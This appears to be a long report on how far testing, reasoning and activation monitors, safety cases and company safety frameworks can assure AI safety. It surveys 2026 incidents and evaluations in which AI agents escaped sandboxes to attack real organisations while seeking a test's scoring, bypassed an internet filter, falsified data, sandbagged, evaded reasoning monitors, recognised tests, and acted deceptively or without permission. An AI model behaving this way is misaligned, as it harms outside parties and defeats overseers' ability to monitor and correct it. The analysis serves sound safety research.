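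Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that engineers repeatedly tested and fixed. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest are harder to find. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. That risk is greater for a neural network, because its developers usually correct it with more training, which may change its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

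### When use stops resembling the tests

These figures all hold only if the tests are a fair sample of later use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. A general-purpose chatbot has millions of users, some of whom are trying to make it misbehave.

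Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much results depend on the setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, describes a test built from the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark. The testers planted an easier route to a solution in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort level, while Astra never attacked it.

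The UK's AI Security Institute also gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get harmful code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI warns against concluding from its own test, which covered just two planted services, that Astra almost never goes beyond its permissions.

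The assumption fails more seriously when a more capable model replaces the one that passed. A model that lacks the skill to break out of its sandbox (the closed environment in which developers run it) will pass every escape test whatever its tendencies, so its passing is no evidence about a successor that has the skill. People also give better models longer jobs and wider permissions. Even a small step between models can reverse a good result. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive in tests than Astra and more willing to go ahead without permission.

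A developer's record with earlier models is only a partial substitute. If we start with no opinion about a development method and it has succeeded all *n* times, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nine safe models in a row would give the tenth a 10 in 11 chance of being safe, which is poor if a failure could be catastrophic. They considered even this formula optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

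Some researchers are more reassured by experience so far. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety, thinks progress has been smooth enough for developers to fail many times and learn from each mistake, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Small steps do make evidence from earlier models more relevant to later ones. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says developers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

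### Models that recognise tests

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that a training method called deliberative alignment had reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The method trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the rate of scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. This fall could mean that the model became more honest, better at noticing tests, or both.

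Apollo's later tests of Astra illustrate the difficulty. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of the model and used six test environments. In one, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs. By the formula above, its true rate under those conditions is probably below 1.5 in 10,000.

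However, Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. At a high effort setting, it did so in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. These percentages are minimum figures, since a model might recognise a test without writing that down. Partly because it had so little time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

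How much this weakens a clean record depends on which tests a model recognises. Suppose it always behaves well when it notices a test, and it notices a random half of 10,000 tests. Only the other 5,000 are informative, so the bound doubles from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, which is a modest loss. But the tests it notices may be far from random. Testers can't give an unproven model control of a real power station, so they have to build imitations, and a capable model may spot nearly all of them. The record would then provide almost no evidence about how the model would behave when controlling a real power station.

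One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the final step, and had Astra and Sol each produce that step with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of attempts and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned this, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness of being tested therefore does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness could explain part of it.

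Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra frequently considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacked outside targets only because it could tell they weren't real, the test exaggerated the danger. The institute did not assume that this was the reason, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then exceeded their permissions.

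### Reading a model's reasoning

Counting good and bad outcomes doesn't show how a model reached them. Developers can learn more from the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which they usually have a second model read to flag anything suspicious. This helps most when an action is ambiguous. For example, if a model does badly at a piece of safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed deliberately, but its chain of thought may contain a plan to fail.

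A model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences its answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* recalls a 2025 paper, co-authored by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, that called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile". One danger is that if graders mark a model down during training for writing that it intends to cheat, it may learn to cheat without saying so. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders never see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

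Astra's written reasoning is less dependable as evidence than that of its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Forkast gives its score for such control as 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests without being caught, it succeeded, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Telling the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was harder to monitor even when the monitor could also see its actions.

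Astra can also do more without written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold in length. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides a second meaning in ordinary-looking text, so tasks that need long reasoning probably still leave a readable record. But that record offers less protection as models need less written reasoning for harder tasks.

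OpenAI has not established why Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, though it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on that reasoning. If the trend continues in later models, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

Most of these findings come from experiments in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what the model can do more than what it tends to do. They still cast some doubt on the fall in flagged misbehaviour across the 54,218 tasks. OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour in those tasks by reading Astra's reasoning, so it might have flagged less partly because the reasoning revealed less. That can't explain all of Astra's better results, because the hacking test counted attacks instead of stated intentions.

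### Examining a model's internals

Developers can also look at activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. A common method is to train a small classifier to distinguish the activations in examples of a behaviour, such as attempts to get round a safeguard, from those in ordinary examples. The classifier can then run alongside the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses such classifiers on every token its agents produce. Suspicious activity goes to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

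A model can't defeat this method just by leaving something out of its written reasoning. Researchers might also find the internal pattern that goes with recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. That would check evaluation awareness more directly than counting how often the model mentions being tested.

Developers have few confirmed cases of a model scheming against them, so they have to train classifiers largely on staged ones, and a classifier that detects staged deception may miss the real kind. A model may also deceive without showing the internal pattern that usually accompanies deception. Internal monitoring gives developers another chance to catch a failure, but any estimate of its miss rate is subject to the same 3/*n* limit.

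### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence. Suppose a developer wants to show that a coding agent will not cause a serious security breach at a particular company. The developer might claim that the agent attempts a breach in at most 1 task in 10,000, that monitors miss at most 1 attempt in 10, and that the sandbox fails to contain at most 1 missed attempt in 100. Replaying tasks would support the first claim, staging attempts to evade the monitors would support the second, and having professional hackers try to break out of the sandbox would support the third. Multiplying the three rates gives a breach in at most 1 task in 10 million.

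The product is too low if the failures are linked. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, so that one version could make up for another's faults. The combination was more reliable than a single version, but much less reliable than if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. An AI agent's failures could be linked even more closely, since an agent able to plan a breach may also be able to hide its reasoning and find a hole in the sandbox. In the worst case both protections fail every time, and the bound goes back to 1 in 10,000.

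The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, support the idea but argue that AI researchers use the term without following much of the established practice.

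Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that developers start AI safety cases too late. In established industries, engineers start a safety case with the design, use it to decide what to build, and update it until the system goes out of service. AI developers mostly use safety cases to justify a release after training is over, by arguing that testers could not find a serious problem. Aircraft engineers also test, but their case for an engine rests on design decisions made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues also criticise work that considers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths. They fault a published example for claiming that a system "poses no risk" of novel cyberattacks and citing test evidence without explaining how it supports the claim.

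Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the method risks producing what engineers call paper safety, a document that makes an existing decision look justified. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly objects that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence than on arguing for a conclusion.

The criticism of timing is sound, but better practice would solve only part of the problem. An aircraft engineer can begin assurance at the design stage because a theory of materials predicts how a thicker part will behave under stress. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's behaviour from its training data and grading. Even if they recorded and justified every decision, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, they would still have to rely on tests to find out how the model behaves.

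OpenAI moved towards that fuller practice on 29 September 2026, when it published guidelines for reinforcement learning that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star". Under the guidelines, developers would clean up training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, stop a run if the model recognises tests more often than a set limit, and keep records that nobody can alter. OpenAI admitted that it would be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

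The guidelines partly answer the complaint about timing, because they apply before a model is finished. But they covered only reinforcement learning, not earlier training or deployment, whereas Feakins and colleagues want one argument for a system's whole life. OpenAI goes further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), where it says that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The reviewers it names are its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. Zvi thought the September plan would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but did not know whether it would be enough.

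On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under the first limit, further progress would depend on evidence that developers can reliably monitor a model. Astra's results suggest that such a limit could soon matter, provided that developers agree on how to measure reliability and are not the only ones judging whether they meet it.

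### "Millions of times safer"

According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the plan for guaranteed safe AI, says companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer" to match the levels of risk people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes.

Russell's figures for acceptable risk vary. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell compares an acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown of one in a million a year with an acceptable risk of extinction of one in 100 million. Some AI chief executives put the actual risk from AI at about one in ten, which is 10 million times that extinction limit. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell puts the acceptable risk of a meltdown at one in ten million a year and of extinction at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes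 that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous", which fits his extinction limits only if the present risk is about one in 1,000.

The larger ratio compares a yearly risk for reactors with executives' estimates that cover the whole future, or at least no fixed period. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times the limit of one in 100 million. David Dalrymple's revised estimate of 5–8%, spread the same way, would still be at least 500,000 times the limit.

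The estimates also differ in quality. Engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown from the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The executives' figures are personal judgments, mostly about systems that don't exist yet, so they don't show that today's models are a million times too dangerous. The asteroid comparison is an even weaker guide to policy, because nobody chose that risk or benefits from it. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the people responsible weigh the cost of further precautions. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and prevent other disasters could defend a higher limit than Russell's on similar grounds.

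These objections affect the size of the ratio much more than the conclusion. If the true risk were a thousand times lower than the executives think, it would still be about a thousand times Russell's limit. His comparison is fair about who should bear the burden of proof, since reactor operators must show that their plants are safe.

Testing alone could not show that an AI met his limit. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating a risk of one in 100 million a year would take 300 million years of operation without a failure, and nobody could learn from a failure that left no survivors. Reactor engineers avoid this problem by calculating the risk of a rare accident from smaller failures they can observe. AI researchers can count smaller failures too, but they do not yet have a tested model of how those failures would combine into a catastrophe.

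## What safety assurances do developers give now, and have they held?

Developers of frontier models publish policies that promise certain procedures for handling dangerous abilities, but none promises that an AGI would serve human interests. Several of the protections behind those promises failed in 2026. In the most serious case, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by pausing some of their work and holding back some models, though outsiders can check little of what they did.

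### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy for models that could do severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Each company sets capability thresholds, levels of skill that would make a model dangerous without extra precautions, and tests its models for those skills. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards, such as filters against misuse or better protection against theft of the model. Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

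OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are necessary, but OpenAI's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI remove that power.

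GPT-6 Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. On 1 September it confirmed Astra as its first model to reach Critical, the highest threshold, and two days later it began a restricted release. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full ability.

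The episode also shows that OpenAI's duty to protect development can begin after the dangerous ability exists. OpenAI learns that a model has reached the Critical level by testing it, and by then much of the training is over.

The other weak point is the word "sufficiently", because OpenAI attaches no number to it. A reactor operator who made the same promise about meltdowns would have to give one. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

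### What the three leading policies promise

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Main promise | Regular risk reports, some outside review, and a public list of safety goals | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Broad deployment only after approval of a safety case |
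| Who judges | Anthropic, with comments from reviewers | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal group | An internal governance body |
| Main limit | No promise to pause alone if rivals are close | May release a Critical model if a rival already has a similar one | Some monitoring tools are still in development |

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 and dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

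The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

There is a reasonable argument for this exception. If a careful company stops alone, a careless one may build the same model a few months later, and the world is no safer. But a promise to pause only with a comfortable lead gives the public little protection in a close race, when a company has most reason to cut corners.

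OpenAI had made a similar exception the year before. Its earlier rule had been to release nothing above "medium risk", but Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on "critical capability levels", and version 3.1 added a set of "tracked" levels in some fields. According to ConductAtlas, a service that follows changes in companies' terms, the central rule is that an internal body must approve a written safety case before any broad deployment. Google DeepMind concedes that its security measures work fully only if the rest of the industry adopts them too. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the tracked levels and a higher security standard, but finds the new governance section thin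 and the whole arrangement dependent on internal judgment.

The boldest wording is on Google DeepMind's website, where the company describes its framework as protocols that "ensure" its most advanced models remain "aligned with human values". The framework itself only "aims to address severe risks". Nothing in it could support "ensure", because no one can prove much about a frontier model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the company's mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and lists loss of control among the risks it grades. But OpenAI doesn't promise to hold AGI back until someone has shown that it will be beneficial.

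Anthropic was blunter with investors when it sold shares to the public in November. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the company's prospectus offers "no assurance" that its safeguards "will prove adequate" or that it will correctly identify which abilities need restricting. The phrase is partly routine, since lawyers put warnings in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, but it accurately describes the evidence.

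### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded the evidence separately, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall results and those for two of the six areas appear below. The "existential safety" area covers companies' preparations for keeping very advanced AI under control.

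| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The last column covers the area most relevant to AGI, which is also the industry's weakest. The panel acknowledged constructive efforts, including Anthropic's misuse filters and Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but judged them "entirely inadequate". It was also sceptical of methods that read models' internals and written reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

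The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Stuart Russell, who sat on the panel, went further and said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim overstates the written policies, which still require safeguards, but their exceptions for competition leave room for such a release.

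The grades are limited evidence. Several reviewers had publicly worried about AI long before they joined. David Krueger, for instance, initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction. Companies also earn credit for publishing information, which helps explain how Anthropic can lead with a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the break-ins that companies disclosed that summer.

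### How Anthropic reached a rating of "low"

Developers publish policies on what they will do, and risk reports and system cards on what they believe about particular models. The most detailed recent judgment about misalignment is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable, unreleased system called Model 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

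Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims. Anthropic says its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning they could not easily do serious harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from known misalignment or from misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and says monitoring, sandboxes and other controls would probably stop either kind from causing a catastrophe. It considers unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely". It also claims that it has considered the right dangers and that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose.

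Anthropic considers those controls only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model's misalignment is both unknown and pervasive. Its rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that such a model is very unlikely to exist.

Four arguments support that claim. The first two are experience with earlier Anthropic models and a direct assessment of the models' alignment. Both depend on somebody noticing bad behaviour, so both would fail if a model hid it well enough. The other two concern training, and Anthropic thinks each makes the problem only "somewhat unlikely".

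Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one. If each of four independent arguments cut the odds of severe misalignment by a factor of five, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 625. If a deceptive model could defeat two of the arguments, the factor would be 25. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the relevant weakness, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

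Anthropic made this judgment about its own models. It also had Claude review the assessment, which is useful for finding mistakes but is not an independent opinion. METR provided an outside review in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers call it "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during that process.

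METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. In response, Anthropic prepared changes, and METR wrote a second review that took account of them. But the conclusion had been public for some time before anyone outside Anthropic tested the argument for it.

A harsher critic, thezvi, complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. He also finds it odd that hacking is not among the report's main categories of danger. This complaint has some force, because Anthropic had disclosed two weeks earlier that its models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the classifiers it relies on to prevent chemical and biological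 misuse, and rud.is notes that it revised its earlier rating in that area as a result.

OpenAI's evidence for Astra was no more conclusive, given Apollo's doubts about its own test results.

### What the break-ins showed

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, during OpenAI's test of an unreleased model's hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, which makes the episode look more like reward hacking than malice.

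Two layers of assurance failed, because the sandbox did not contain the agents and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm in time. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. A safety case that relied heavily on monitoring to catch escapes from the sandbox would have been wrong in this instance.

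The attack also fell largely outside what OpenAI's framework was designed to cover. The model had not yet been released, so the safeguards required before release did not yet apply. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepted that it needed stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

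On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic blamed the test setup. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

These cases weaken a different part of the assurance, because the tests themselves did the damage. Developers run hacking tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, but in these tests the models could reach real targets. The public also had no chance to judge these failures for more than three months, between April and the end of July.

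OpenAI then tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes. About a month later, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access, the kind of control OpenAI had just strengthened, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and the harm was slight compared with July. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI also disclosed in late September that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

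In fairness to the companies, testers often have to switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and a model without them behaves differently from the product customers use. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra with OpenAI's hacking classifiers turned off, so its results do not measure how often the public version would attack anyone. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face attack and publish their own reports.

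That defence is strong for chatbots on sale today but weaker for AGI, because a company would have to train and test an AGI before selling it. People running experiments inside the company would be the first to depend on the safeguards, with some protections off and possibly a mistake in the set-up. The 2026 incidents happened under those conditions.

### Pauses and withheld models

The companies gave up time and probably money because of safety concerns. The table combines their own announcements with news reports.

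| Company | What it held back | Duration or status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos | February to June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
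| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Paused in September, until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Postponed from November 2026 to January 2027 |

OpenAI gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did poorly in internal safety tests. This is the best evidence that a company's internal checks can stop a product, as a working safety process should. But giving up a public release doesn't remove the risks of using the model inside the company.

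Anthropic announced its latest delay on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Mediafax's *Anthropic pune frână lansării modelelor avansate de AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six extra weeks a precaution and said no particular safety problem had prompted them. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

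Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Anthropic had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, so the announcement was less new than the headlines suggested. The writer accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

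Verification is the strongest of these points. If outsiders cannot observe a pause, they have only the company's word for it, even if the company is sincere. Anthropic's lost lead is harder to dismiss. Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. But so far each company has decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and the pauses with known ends have lasted weeks or a few months. A company would face a very different choice if alignment turned out to need years of research.

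### Has Anthropic crossed its AI research threshold?

Anthropic has a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner explains that a company model could meet it in two ways. The first is to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. No Claude model is close to doing this. The second is for progress across models to double, so that one year brings as much as two years would have at the earlier pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes this or only expects it.

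Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute still does, methods must now contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Work on methods would then have to go three times as fast. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, that work would have to go 2.5 times as fast.

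Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times as much, because ideas become harder to find as the easier ones run out. Her estimate, which she describes as very uncertain, is close to the figure from the informal staff polls.

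Anthropic changed its public position several times in 2026. Its public August report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, but the confidential version was less definite. According to Brinsa, the confidential version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which left open whether AI had doubled the speed. The October prospectus still stated that no current model had exceeded the threshold.

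METR's later estimate of 1.9 put Anthropic very close to the threshold, with an uncertainty range extending well to both sides. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR found it plausible that the company had done so with the models that existed on 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

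Much of this disagreement is about how to read the rule. Someone who requires a measured factor of at least two can say that 1.9 falls short, while someone who accepts "about twice", or who counts what Anthropic expects from its next models, can say that the company has crossed the threshold. The comparison also depends on how much progress there would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

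Anthropic's next two documents show how much the interpretation matters. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are compatible because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. But Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, and the forecasts behind the decision are not public.

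Using expectations is sensible because benchmark results appear after the research that produced them, and a warning issued only once the evidence was complete would come too late. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to examine than a measurement, and Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind.

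Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. By then, it plans to have stronger protection against theft, systematic alignment assessments and a system called "eyes on everything", which would record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also aimed to find ways round its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which reward people for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal for its classifiers against biological weapons in October, almost three months early. On its other plans, Anthropic said only, in its November filing, that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and that further reports would follow.

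## Could an AGI serve human interests without a guarantee?

An AGI could serve human interests even if nobody had shown in advance that it would. Some alignment researchers expect this, while others expect human extinction unless governments step in. They disagree more about whether the behaviour of today's models is good evidence of how more capable ones will behave than about how today's models behave.

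### The argument for optimism

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought existing methods would be enough to keep AI systems under human control. He makes his case in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* and in other published comments. It has four premises:

1. Models absorb an understanding of human values from the text they learn from.
2. Progress is gradual, so developers can find failures and correct them.
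3. No single new model will gain enough power to make a failure permanent.
4. Current models already behave fairly well.

Jan Leike of Anthropic relies mainly on the second premise. He told Transformer that developers can "evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". The researcher Quintin Pope argued earlier, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that alignment is much easier than Yudkowsky claims. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence.

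David Dalrymple had based the Safeguarded AI programme on the assumption that nobody could trust advanced AI. But in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Transformer reports that he did so because current models were more aligned than he had expected and because he had become optimistic about using aligned but weaker models to watch stronger ones.

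The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast episode from later in 2026, explains how he judged the models. Since GPT-2, he had questioned each new one in private to find out whether it was becoming wise, and for years he thought the answer was no. He calls OpenAI's o3 "a pathological liar", which he blames on too much training against automatic graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were the first models to impress him, and his estimate has since fallen below 5%. He also expects aligned AIs to cooperate, because he thinks they share one idea of goodness while each rogue system would go wrong in its own way.

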